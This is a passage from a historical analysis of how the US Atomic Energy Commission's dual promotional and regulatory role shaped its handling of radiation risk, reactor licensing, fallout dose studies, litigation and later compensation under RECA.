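In January 1970 the chairman of the Federal Radiation Council responded to Gofman and Tamplin by promising a review of the risks, and the Council asked the National Academy of Sciences to carry it out. The Academy published its report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, in November 1972. Its committee estimated that exposing the whole population to the existing limit would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. The committee judged the limit "unnecessarily high", because the country could meet its needs with far less exposure.

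The Academy's best estimate was about a third of Gofman and Tamplin's first figure and less than a fifth of their second. The real gap was smaller because the Academy counted deaths, while Gofman and Tamplin counted cases, many of them curable. The Academy largely agreed with them that the limit should be lowered. So did the Commission's own regulatory staff, who had been working on stricter rules for reactor emissions.

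Walker calls the pair's estimates implausible. That criticism is fair if they are predictions about nuclear power, because the public never received anything close to the permitted dose, but it is less fair to their estimate of risk. In 2006 another Academy committee estimated that 10 rads of gamma rays would cause cancer in about one of every hundred people exposed. At that rate, 34 million person-rads a year would cause about 34,000 cancers, roughly half of them fatal.

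### Mancuso and the Hanford workers

In 1964 the Commission hired Mancuso, a specialist in occupational disease at the University of Pittsburgh, to find out whether low doses of radiation had harmed workers at Hanford and several other nuclear plants. Hanford workers wore badges that measured radiation from outside the body. The Hanford Environmental Health Foundation (1978), which provided the plant's health service and collected the data, reported that it learned from the Social Security Administration which workers had died and took the causes from state death certificates.

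Hanford had kept most workers' doses low, so the study would probably find nothing unless the risk was much larger than the usual estimates. *The Health Effects of Low-Dose Radiation on Atomic Workers*, an article based on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, alleges that the Commission funded the study despite doubts about its design because it wanted proof to show workers that they were safe.

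In 1974 a researcher in Washington State reported an excess of cancer among Hanford workers. Mancuso said that officials then wanted to use his preliminary findings to refute the report, and that he lost his contract because he refused to release them. The contract ended in 1977, under the Commission's successors. Energy officials said they ended it because his work was not producing publishable results.

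Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found in their *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979) that officials had long been dissatisfied with Mancuso and had seriously considered replacing him years before the 1974 report. They criticised the government for not replacing him sooner. This makes Mancuso's unproven allegation of retaliation less likely to be true, though his refusal could still have hastened a decision that officials were already considering.

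The choice of replacements is easier to criticise. The government gave the study to contractors that also helped it develop nuclear power, including the laboratory at Hanford, so the structural conflict of interest continued after the Commission was abolished. The auditors did not think these contractors were necessarily bad choices, but said such arrangements often create an "image problem".

### What the Hanford data could show

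Mancuso published his results late in 1977 with Alice Stewart and the statistician George Kneale. They claimed that radiation had caused far more cancer at Hanford than standard estimates predicted. They had compared the badge doses of workers who died of cancer with those of workers who died of other causes. This comparison can mislead because a worker's total dose grows over the years and cancer was becoming a more common cause of death. Workers who died later would therefore tend to have higher doses and be more likely to have died of cancer, even if radiation had no effect. Critics thought the paper had not properly allowed for this.

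Gilbert (1984), in *The Hanford Study*, describes a better test. For each worker who died of a particular cancer, she took the average dose of similar workers who were still alive at the same age and in the same period. She then calculated

score = (total dose of the dead − total of those averages) ÷ √(sum of the variances),

where the variances measure how widely the doses in each comparison group were spread. If radiation has no effect, the score should be near zero, and chance will rarely push it above 2.

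Of 17 types of cancer, only multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, showed a significant link with dose, and that link depended on three deaths. If each of 17 independent tests has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58 per cent.

Kneale, Stewart and Mancuso later adopted a method much like Gilbert's, but Gilbert found a new error in their work. They sorted workers by the highest level of internal monitoring each one reached, and applied that category to his whole career. A man who died early might never have had the chance to reach the higher categories, which biased the results towards finding harm.

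Gilbert had a conflict of interest of her own because she worked, with Energy Department money, at the Hanford laboratory that had taken over part of Mancuso's study. But two other groups, one of them British, also reanalysed the data and failed to confirm the 1977 claims. Gilbert found no increase with dose for most cancers combined, but she acknowledged that the statistical uncertainty was wide enough to allow a risk ten times the standard estimate.

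## Did the same conflict weaken the safety regulation of nuclear power?

The Commission's wish to see private nuclear plants built weakened its regulation of them. In 1956 it approved a reactor near Detroit despite the doubts of its safety advisers, and in 1965 it withheld new estimates of the harm an accident could do. But its regulators also opposed dangerous sites and demanded expensive safety equipment, and no accident at a licensed power station in those years is known to have harmed the public.

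### How a company got a licence

A company that wanted to build a nuclear plant usually began by talking privately with the Commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time group of outside experts. It then filed an application describing the accidents it thought credible and how it would prevent them. If the staff and the committee were satisfied, the Commission issued a construction permit. Once the company had built the plant and supplied the final design, it needed a second approval to begin operating.

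The physicist Edward Teller chaired the first safety committee, which his friends called the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". He asked designers to guard against the worst accident they could imagine. The committee then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse.

But the wish to promote nuclear power also affected the process. The division that handled licences from 1955 also helped companies enter the industry, and its first hazards staff were an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries. The rules allowed a company to start building before it had solved all its technical problems, and gave little detail on how safe a plant had to be. Much therefore depended on judgements made in private meetings. Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and Mazuzan and Walker describe this feeling as widespread in the agency.

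### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor named after Enrico Fermi on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Most power reactors use water to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. The Fermi reactor would use fast neutrons, which could also turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, producing more fuel than the reactor consumed. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would carry away the heat.

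The Commission had generated power this way only in a small reactor in Idaho, and part of that reactor's core had melted in November 1955. The accident happened during a risky experiment and lasted two seconds. Heat bent the fuel rods, which sped up the chain reaction, and an operator then used the slower of two methods to stop it.

On 6 June 1956 the advisory committee wrote that there was not enough information to assure that the Fermi reactor could operate at its site "without public hazard". Some members wanted a prototype built in a remote place first. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and one of the more optimistic members, warned that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail".

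Three weeks later Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although the Commission had not yet voted on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee. The Commission refused to give the letter to Michigan's governor. It asked the Joint Committee to keep its copy confidential, and the Joint Committee sent the copy back.

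On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, agreed that there were unsolved safety problems but expected the company to solve them before it asked to operate the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance, a former car company executive, said the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit without being satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". He was openly considering the progress of nuclear power in a decision about safety. Murray dissented, and the other commissioners declined to mention his dissent in the press release.

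The Commission had a defence for granting the permit. Brooks had told Price that the advisers should take the most cautious view and leave the Commission to decide how much risk to accept. The permit did not allow the company to operate the reactor, and the Commission planned more research. The committee's chairman called the result "temporarily a happy solution". Officials also had an ordinary reason for keeping the letter private, since they wanted advisers to speak freely. But that reason was not scientific, so withholding the letter until October, two months after the decision, was still suppression.

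Three labour unions challenged the permit, and in 1960 an appeals court ruled that the Commission had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that a construction permit required only reasonable assurance about the "general type" of reactor. He added that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Commission could not consider its investment when deciding whether to let it operate. Justice William Douglas dissented, doubting that the Commission could ignore the investment in practice, because once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

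The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of metal came loose inside it and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. Brooks had warned about this kind of trivial detail ten years earlier, although the plant's safeguards did contain the accident.

Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the Commission's handling of the case suggested it was "overzealous in pursuing its promotional functions" and began to damage its credibility as a regulator. In 1957 Congress required the advisory committee to report publicly on every power reactor and the Commission to hold a hearing before licensing one.

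### Two estimates of a disaster

These reforms were part of the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $500 million in government coverage for a nuclear accident, in addition to private insurance. General Electric had told Congress that without such a law it would stop work on a large plant in Illinois.

While Congress considered the bill, the Commission asked its Brookhaven laboratory how bad an accident could be. It published the study in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed a reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case considered, half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped.

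They could not calculate how likely this was. A few experts guessed between one chance in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, but the researchers warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They then used the most pessimistic guess to estimate the danger from 100 reactors, assuming 3,000 deaths in each accident:

100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year on average.

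Among about 170 million Americans, that is roughly one chance in 57 million per person. The study put the risk at one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for car accidents. Like the Commission's national figures for fallout, this number averaged a local danger over the whole country.

By 1964 utilities were planning much larger reactors, and the Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in 1967. After a question from Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee, the Commission asked Brookhaven to update the study. Some officials hoped that better engineering would lower its estimates.

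| | 1957 study | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100–200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths | up to 3,400 | up to 45,000 |
| Injuries | up to 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | up to $7 billion | $17 billion |

The figure of 45,000 deaths was an early estimate, and Brookhaven soon decided to leave casualties out because the numbers were very uncertain and would cause great alarm. The injury figure for the update comes from the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, which calls the update a 1965 "issue" of the report, although the Commission never issued it.

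The estimates assumed that the safety systems failed and that the reactor building had a large hole in it. Walker explains that either assumption about the safety systems posed a problem for the Commission. If the researchers assumed that the systems worked, the estimates would show little harm outside the plant, and Congress might see no need to renew the insurance law. Assuming failure would give opponents of nuclear power frightening numbers.

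The Commission hoped that estimates of probability would make the numbers less alarming. Its consultants had records covering 1,500 reactor-years, the combined operating time of all the reactors. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each reactor is p, the chance of having none in that period is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 500, which was the consultants' upper limit. With 100 reactors, a risk that high would mean a catastrophe every five years on average. The consultants believed the real risk was smaller, but the operating record was too short to prove it.

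The Commission's staff showed the drafts to industry representatives, who urged them not to publish the results. Commissioner John Palfrey, a lawyer, pointed out that the Commission was considering reactors in cities while arguing that manufacturers could not bear the cost of an accident. The public would reasonably ask why city residents should accept a risk that the companies would not. But he eventually went along with his colleagues. In June 1965 the Commission sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter acknowledging that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, without giving numbers. When an opponent of nuclear plants asked for the update, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

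The Commission clearly suppressed the estimates. They had serious weaknesses, but it withheld them mainly because it feared the public's reaction, and then misled people about the work. Walker thinks scientists lost little, since the update contained no major advance in method, but he concludes that the agency's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The papers came out in 1973, after critics used the Freedom of Information Act.

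### Did separating the staff in 1961 help?

Until 1961 the regulators reported to the general manager, who also supervised the promotion of nuclear power. Commissioner Loren Olson, a lawyer, proposed a director of regulation who would answer only to the commissioners. The general manager objected that this would duplicate staff and burden the commissioners with coordination. The commissioners approved the proposal anyway, partly because they feared that Congress might otherwise impose a more drastic change. Price became the first director in March 1961.

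The new arrangement did not protect the accident study. Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, led the update and suggested ways to obscure its findings. He was supposed to be independent of the promotional staff, but he worked for the same five commissioners, and officials from the reactor development division pressed him to soften the results.

The regulators were tougher when they judged individual plants. In 1964 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, very close to the San Andreas fault. The advisory committee thought the design acceptable, but Price's staff judged the site unsuitable, and the company abandoned the project after spending millions of dollars on it. That year another utility dropped plans for a large reactor in the middle of New York City after regulators raised doubts. In 1966 the advisory committee pressed for better emergency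 cooling at two large plants.

Some companies thought the regulators were too strict even before 1961. In 1960 hearing examiner Samuel Jensch delayed a Massachusetts plant's operating licence by 45 days so that the advisory committee could review minor changes that the staff considered harmless. The Commission found it easier to be strict about one site or design than to publish evidence that could turn people against nuclear power in general.

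The Commission's record on routine emissions was also mixed. In 1969 Minnesota tried to limit radioactive releases from a new plant much more strictly than the Commission did. The Commission argued that only the federal government could regulate these releases, and the courts agreed. But in June 1971, with Gofman and Tamplin's criticism still in the news, the Commission proposed design targets that would hold the dose at a plant's boundary to about 0.005 rad a year, roughly a hundredth of the existing limit for an individual. Most plants already released far less than the old limit allowed, so the targets required a smaller reduction than that ratio suggests. This also shows that the Commission could have asked for lower releases earlier.

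### Calvert Cliffs

At Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, residents worried that two reactors would discharge hot water into Chesapeake Bay. The Commission had long held that it could regulate only radiation, and a federal court had agreed in 1969. Then the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its major decisions.

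The Commission adopted rules that changed its licensing as little as possible. Its hearing boards would consider effects other than radiation only if someone raised them, and not at all in hearings announced before March 1971. If another agency certified that a plant met its water standards, the Commission would not make its own assessment. For plants already under construction, the Commission would delay the full review until the company applied to operate.

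In July 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected these rules. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". He objected to delaying reviews because changes become more expensive as construction continues. Douglas had made much the same argument about safety ten years earlier. The Commission had a legitimate concern that reviews would delay plants and cause power shortages, but Congress had not exempted nuclear plants from the law.

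James Schlesinger, an economist who became chairman that August, accepted the ruling and told industry leaders not to expect the Commission to fight their political battles. Licensing nearly stopped for about a year and a half while the staff carried out the reviews.

### The hearings on emergency cooling

When a reactor shuts down, the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7 per cent of full power. In a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, that is roughly 200 megawatts of heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system quickly supplies more water. During the accident study, Brookhaven's project director had concluded that large reactors required "complete reliance" on such safeguards. By the late 1960s, experts recognised that a melted core might break through the reactor building.

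Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system on a full-sized reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested one on a small, electrically heated model, and most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe. The result cast doubt on the computer calculations that the regulators relied on, though it did not show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in important ways. In June 1971 the Commission issued interim criteria that required companies to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300°F.

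Critics challenged the criteria in licensing cases, so the Commission held a single national hearing. It ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the Commission's witnesses and obtained internal documents. Several of the Commission's own experts disputed the criteria. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, of its regulatory staff, doubted that the calculations were good enough to support licensing decisions, and specialists at the Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories had similar doubts.

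William Cottrell, who ran Oak Ridge's nuclear safety programme, was one of the doubters. In 1964 he complained that Brookhaven's accident study was too pessimistic and would harm nuclear power. By the end of 1971 he was telling the Commission that his group was not certain the interim criteria were adequate. His earlier view makes it hard to dismiss him as an opponent of the industry.

The hearings also showed that although the 1961 separation had given the regulators their own director, they still depended on a promotional division for evidence. They needed experiments to check the companies' calculations, but the reactor development division controlled most of the money for safety research. Its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the fast breeder reactor and believed that good engineering made many of the experiments less urgent.

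In December 1973 the Commission lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and set tighter rules for the calculations. Tests on a small nuclear reactor in Idaho finally began in the late 1970s. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. The systems were probably better than the critics feared, but the Commission did not have the evidence to show this in 1972.

### Why Congress lost confidence

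By 1974 the Commission had also damaged its reputation for handling nuclear waste. It had chosen an old salt mine in Kansas to store waste permanently, then dropped the plan after state geologists found that water might get in through old drill holes. In 1973 a tank at Hanford leaked about 115,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid.

These failures weakened the Joint Committee's ability to protect the Commission. Other members of Congress had usually accepted the committee's judgement on nuclear matters, but now they could also get advice from environmental groups and dissenting scientists. Opponents of nuclear power thought the Commission was too close to the industry to regulate it. Many supporters also wanted a separate regulator, because they were tired of licensing delays and hoped the public would trust its decisions more.

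The oil embargo of October 1973 gave Congress another reason to separate the Commission's promotional and regulatory work. President Richard Nixon wanted to combine federal energy research in one agency, and reactor licensing did not fit well there. Senator Clinton Anderson had suggested the separation in 1956 in response to the Fermi permit, and Congress voted for it in 1974.

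## What did later dose studies, cancer studies and courts find?

After 1979, researchers estimated the radiation doses that people near the Nevada Test Site had received. They found that the Commission had estimated the gamma-ray dose about correctly but had missed a much larger dose from radioactive iodine in milk. Fallout probably caused thyroid disease and some leukemia in the region, though nobody can say how many cases. A federal judge found the government negligent in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the judgment because the government was legally immune. Congress has since compensated tens of thousands of people without requiring proof that fallout caused their illnesses.

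### The gamma dose

The Energy Department, which had inherited the weapons programme, began its own review in 1979. According to its *Project Overview* (2004), staff collected more than 200,000 documents and combined old measurements with computer models. They estimated that communities near the site received 86,000 person-R of radiation from sources outside the body between 1951 and 1975, with the greatest exposures in St. George, Ely and Las Vegas.

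The 2006 Academy estimate implies about one cancer for every 1,000 person-rads. At that rate, 86,000 person-R would cause about 86 cancers over the lifetimes of the people in those communities, or fewer if one allows for time spent indoors.

*External radiation exposure of the population of Utah from Nevada weapons tests* used caesium-137 and plutonium from the tests, which stay in the soil for decades, to work back to the gamma dose. The highest exposures in any sizeable town were at St. George and Hurricane, about 4 R outdoors from all the tests of 1951 to 1958. Gamma readings taken at the time had given about 3.7 R for St. George, so the two methods agreed. John Bugher's 1953 figure of up to 6 R from the Harry test alone was, if anything, too high.

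The soil samples also showed, unexpectedly, that exposure fell below 0.2 R in parts of south-central Utah but rose to between 1 and 2 R in the northern valleys around Provo, Salt Lake City and Ogden, where about half a million people lived. At 1 R each, they received 500,000 person-R, which would cause about 500 cancers by the same rule. That is almost six times the estimate for the communities near the site. No study could detect these cases, because roughly 200,000 of those people would develop cancer anyway. The estimate of 500 depends on the linear no-threshold model.

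### The dose from milk

The Energy Department's review also covered fallout in food. *ORERP (Off-Site Radiation Exposure Review Project) internal dose estimates for individuals* describes the method. A computer model called PATHWAY traced radioactive material from fields and pasture into food and calculated how much people in each of four age groups would have swallowed after each test. The researchers then converted those amounts into doses to 22 organs.

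*Ingestion of Nevada Test Site Fallout* (1996) reported a far higher dose to the thyroid than to any other organ. Most of the thyroid dose came from fresh milk, and a very few infants might have received more than 100 rads. For other organs, food added less than 3 per cent to the dose from gamma rays, so swallowed fallout can hardly explain the leukemia deaths Edward Weiss had counted. The Commission's neglect of food therefore mattered little for most cancers but a great deal for thyroid disease.

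University of Utah researchers estimated a dose for each person in a group drawn from the 1965 school survey. They asked the pupils' parents, mostly mothers, what the children had eaten and where the family's milk came from. Richard Kerber and colleagues published the first results in *A cohort study of thyroid disease in relation to fallout* (1993). The university's team later found that the computer program had not counted all the iodine the cows ate and that an important file was corrupt. Lyon, Alder and colleagues reported the corrected doses in *Thyroid Disease Associated With Exposure to the Nevada Nuclear Weapons Test Site* (2006).

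| Estimate | Whose dose | Thyroid dose (rads) |
|---|---|---|
| Knapp, 1963 | St. George infant, from Harry | 120–440 |
| Blumenthal and colleagues, 1963 | St. George infant, from Harry | 100–700 |
| Mays, 1963 | St. George infant, from Harry | 68 |
| *Ingestion of Nevada Test Site Fallout*, 1996 | Infants in communities with measurable fallout | Over 100 in a very few cases |
| *A cohort study of thyroid disease in relation to fallout*, 1993 | The most exposed person in the Utah group | 460 |
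| Lyon and colleagues, 2006 | Children living in Washington County, Utah, or Lincoln County, Nevada, when Harry exploded; all tests | 22 on average |

These figures measure slightly different things. The average of 22 rads covers children up to about six years old, whose thyroids were larger than an infant's, and includes children whose families bought milk from elsewhere. An infant drinking fresh local milk would have received considerably more. Even so, the later work suggests that Harold Knapp's range fits the worst-exposed infants better than the typical infant. Charles Mays's estimate of 68 rads, which he had called the less reliable one, looks closer to the typical infant's dose.

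Knapp was right on the most important point. The average child in those two counties received a thyroid dose more than five times the highest gamma total for any sizeable Utah town, and a few children received a hundred times that total.

### Iodine across the country

In early 1983 Congress ordered a study of iodine doses to the whole population, which the National Cancer Institute took fourteen years to publish. According to a National Academies review, the institute used sheets of gummed film that had caught fallout at stations around the country to estimate how much iodine-131 landed in each county. It then estimated how much reached people, mainly through milk. The institute's *NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests* (1997) says the exposure lasted about two months after each of 90 tests.

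CancerNetwork, a medical news service, reported that the 160 million people then living in the 48 states received an average of 2 rads to the thyroid. Hundahl's *Perspective* (1998), a summary for cancer doctors, gives the average as 1 to 4 rads. The average was as high as 16 rads in the worst counties, several of them in Montana and Idaho. Young children received roughly three to seven times the average for their county, so a child in one of the worst counties could have received about as much as Mays had estimated for St. George.

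The 0.1 R figure that the Commission cited to the White House in 1956 did not include the dose to the thyroid, the organ most at risk. Radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests alone gave the average American thyroid twenty times that amount.

The institute's staff separately estimated that the iodine would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers over people's lifetimes, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The highest figure is nearly nineteen times the lowest. Neither the doses nor the risk per rad were well known, and scientists still doubted, as Mays had in 1966, whether iodine-131 was as harmful as X-rays. The British risk estimate that Mays used gives

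160,000,000 people × 2 rads × 35 cancers per million person-rads = 11,200 cancers,

almost exactly the institute's lower limit. That is a generous use of his rate, because it treats everyone as being as sensitive as an infant. Most thyroid cancers are curable, so deaths would be far fewer.

Two Academy committees reviewed this work, including the cancer estimates, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Executive Summary*. They thought the national average was reasonable but the county figures were too uncertain to estimate any one person's dose. They advised against screening everyone for thyroid cancer because doctors would find many harmless lumps and operate on some of them.

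### Leukemia

Joseph Lyon, an epidemiologist at the University of Utah, and colleagues published *Childhood Leukemias Associated with Fallout from Nuclear Testing* in February 1979, weeks after Weiss's paper became public. They collected records of deaths among Utah children under 15 from 1944 to 1975 and divided the state into high-fallout counties in the south and east and low-fallout counties in the north. Within each area, they compared children exposed during the tests of 1951 to 1958 with children who lived earlier or later.

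In the high-fallout counties, the exposed children died of leukemia at 2.44 times the rate of the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 5.03. The interval is wide because childhood leukemia is rare and few people lived in those counties. Other childhood cancers showed no consistent pattern.

Lyon's group pointed out that leukemia among the unexposed children in the high-fallout counties was only about half the national rate. Nobody knew why. Among the exposed children it rose to slightly above the national rate. Charles Land, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, argued that the study might have found an unusually low starting point rather than an effect of fallout. In 1984 he, Frank McKay and Stella Machado tested the finding with national death records for 1950 to 1978. *Childhood Leukemia and Fallout from the Nevada Nuclear Tests* found no pattern that supported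 an effect of fallout and attributed the earlier finding to the low Utah rate of 1944 to 1949.

The soil measurements also showed that much of south-central Utah had received less gamma radiation than the northern valleys that Lyon's group had used as the low-fallout area. This makes fallout a less obvious explanation for the excess, but it doesn't explain the excess away, because sorting people into the wrong groups usually makes a real effect look smaller. In 1987 Land and his colleagues did find more leukemia than expected in the southwestern counties nearest the site, where exposure had been highest.

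In *Leukemia in Utah and Radioactive Fallout From the Nevada Test Site* (1990), Walter Stevens and colleagues compared 1,177 people who had died of leukemia with 5,330 who had died of other causes. They used Mormon church records to trace where each person had lived, then estimated each person's bone marrow dose. People in the highest-dose group, with 0.6 to 3 rads, had about 1.7 times the odds of leukemia of those in the lowest. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 3.1, so chance could explain the difference.

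Edward Lewis's 1957 estimate predicts a much smaller effect. About 60 of every million Americans died of leukemia each year in the 1950s. By his rule, 2 rads would add four deaths per million each year, multiplying the death rate by about 1.07. That ratio is also within the interval. The study was too small to distinguish a negligible effect from a tripling of the risk.

The association was strongest in people who were under 20 when exposed and developed acute leukemia before 1964, with a ratio of 7.8 (interval 1.9 to 32). There was already reason to expect a strong association in this subgroup, because children are more sensitive to radiation and leukemia is the first cancer to appear after exposure. The result is therefore less likely to be due to chance than extreme subgroup results usually are. The agreement with Weiss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later studies probably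 included many of the deaths he had counted.

### Thyroid disease

The thyroid evidence is better, since the doses were higher and doctors examined people directly. Of the 4,818 pupils in the original group, 3,122 were examined again in 1985 and 1986, and 2,473 had enough information for the 1993 analysis. Kerber's team found 19 thyroid neoplasms, which are benign or malignant tumours. The 169 people with doses above 40 rads had 3.4 times the risk of a neoplasm of those with the lowest doses. Rates of cancer and nodules also rose with dose, but those increases could have been due to chance.

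The 2006 revision raised the ratio for neoplasms in the highest-dose group from 3.4 to 7.5, although the average dose for the most exposed counties did not change. The researchers had revised the doses assigned to individuals and had asked three doctors to review the diagnoses without knowing anyone's exposure. The doctors reclassified three people from harmless nodules to neoplasms, which could change the ratio considerably because there were only about twenty cases in all.

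Lyon and colleagues also found a clear link between radiation and thyroiditis, an inflammation of the thyroid gland. The excess risk for each 100 rads was 4.9 times the normal risk, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 10.0. In 1966 the Surgeon General had no proof that radiation caused the inflamed thyroids in St. George, but the later work suggests that radiation was a likely cause of some of them.

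Both analyses relied on parents recalling a child's diet three decades later, and nearly half the original pupils dropped out before the final analysis. There were also too few cancers to estimate cancer risk separately. A comparison of 18,545 thyroid cancers in eight American cancer registries with county iodine doses partly fills that gap, although county averages are a crude substitute for individual doses. For radiation received before a child's first birthday, the excess risk was 1.8 times the normal risk per 100 rads, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.2, which excludes zero.

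### *Allen v. United States*

Irene Allen and other residents of Utah, Nevada and Arizona sued the government in 1979. Judge Bruce Jenkins, who tried the case in Salt Lake City, wrote in *Allen v. United States* that they claimed officials had a continuing duty to run the tests safely, warn people of the risks and take precautions to reduce their exposure. Jenkins tried 24 claims as examples for the rest because there were so many plaintiffs, nearly 1,200 by the time of the appeal.

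Causation was a problem because a tumour caused by radiation looks like any other. A study can suggest what share of the cases in a group would not have happened without the exposure:

share due to exposure = (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio.

Civil courts normally require proof that a hazard more likely than not caused the harm, which means a ratio above 2. Lyon's 1979 figure of 2.44 implies a 59 per cent probability of causation, but the lower end of his interval implies 15 per cent. Jenkins did not require a fixed number. He held that if the government had carelessly put an identifiable group at greater risk, and a member of that group developed a disease consistent with the hazard, a court could find that the hazard had caused it unless the government offered persuasive evidence otherwise. Other evidence, such as the person's age, dose and type of cancer, had to support the connection.

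In May 1984 he ruled that the government had been negligent. He accepted that courts could not review the decision to test bombs in Nevada. But he found that officials had failed to warn people adequately, measure their exposure properly or teach them simple precautions, all of which he treated as ordinary duties of care. He entered judgment against the government on nine claims, most of them for leukemia, and for the government on fourteen, while one claim remained open.

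In April 1987, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, reversed Jenkins in *Allen v. United States*. It had already reversed the fraud ruling in the sheep case. The law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims over a "discretionary function or duty", meaning choices that involve policy. The judges held that this exclusion also covered the safety programme, because the Commission had decided how much to warn and monitor as part of planning the tests. They would not second-guess how it balanced safety against its other aims.

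The Commission's freedom to set its own health standards thus protected the government from liability. If the law had required the Commission to test milk or give specific warnings, the government could not have defended a failure to do so as a policy choice.

Because the government was immune, the appeals judges did not need to decide its other argument, that it had breached no duty, and the question of fault was left unresolved. The Tenth Circuit (1998) later cited the case for the rule that the exception applies even where employees were negligent. According to *Roberts v. United States* (1989), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, a court must dismiss such a claim for lack of jurisdiction, the power to hear it. The Supreme Court declined to review *Allen* in January 1988. Jenkins's findings, one judge's careful assessment after a long trial, therefore have no legal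 force, but no higher court rejected them on the evidence.

Judge Monroe McKay, who had dissented in the sheep case, agreed that the law required this result. He complained that the old rule "the king can do no wrong" still applied to the federal government, and said only Congress could change it.

### Payment without proof of cause

Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, in which it apologised to the people affected. The act originally offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived downwind, $75,000 to participants in the tests and $100,000 to uranium miners.

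The programme closed to new claims in June 2024 after Congress let it lapse, but Congress revived it in July 2025 until the end of 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) sets out the changes. Downwinders and test participants now receive $100,000, and the downwind area covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, plus parts of Nevada and Arizona. New Mexico is included because of the first atomic test, in 1945. Congress also added people who lived near certain nuclear waste sites in four other states.

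| Claims to 24 August 2026 | Approved | Denied | Pending | Benefits approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | 31,175 | 5,329 | 21,891 | $1.75 billion |
| Test participants | 5,837 | 4,027 | 112 | $0.43 billion |
| Uranium workers | 9,812 | 5,165 | 1,203 | $0.98 billion |
| People near waste sites | 5,170 | 1 | 17,946 | $0.23 billion |

By 17 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) had received more than 67,000 claims since the revival and approved more than 14,000 of them, worth over $1 billion.

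According to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014) page, claimants do not have to prove causation. A downwinder generally needs to show a year's presence in the area during the testing period and a diagnosis on the list. Someone who spent 1955 in Salt Lake City and later developed colon cancer would qualify. A dose of 4 rads, more than almost anyone in Utah received from gamma rays, would cause cancer in about four people in a thousand, while about 400 in a thousand get it anyway. By the formula above, fallout would account for about 1 per cent of the cancers in such a group. Most downwinders who received payments would probably have become ill without the tests, although nobody can identify the exceptions. Fallout is far more likely to have caused thyroid cancer in someone who drank milk from a family cow in St. George as a baby.

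The case for the miners is stronger. A miner with a listed disease qualifies after one year underground or 40 working-level months of exposure. He could have legally reached that exposure in less than three and a half years under the limit the Commission defended in 1967.

Members of Congress are still arguing over whom the law should cover. Obee (2026) reports in *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* that James Moylan, Guam's delegate, introduced another bill on 17 August 2026 to expand the law.

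## Was the double mandate the cause?

The dual mandate made the Commission's failures more likely and harder to correct, but it was not their only cause. Presidents wanted the weapons, secrecy kept critics from seeing the evidence, and health agencies that did not make weapons often gave the public similar reassurances. The mandate explains the Commission's handling of nuclear power better than its handling of weapons tests.

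### The structural argument

The case against the dual mandate has four steps:

1. Congress made one body responsible both for testing weapons and for protecting people from the tests.
2. Only the weapons were urgent, and only progress on weapons brought officials credit.
3. The same body collected most of the evidence about harm and decided what to publish.
4. Officials therefore read doubtful evidence in favour of testing.

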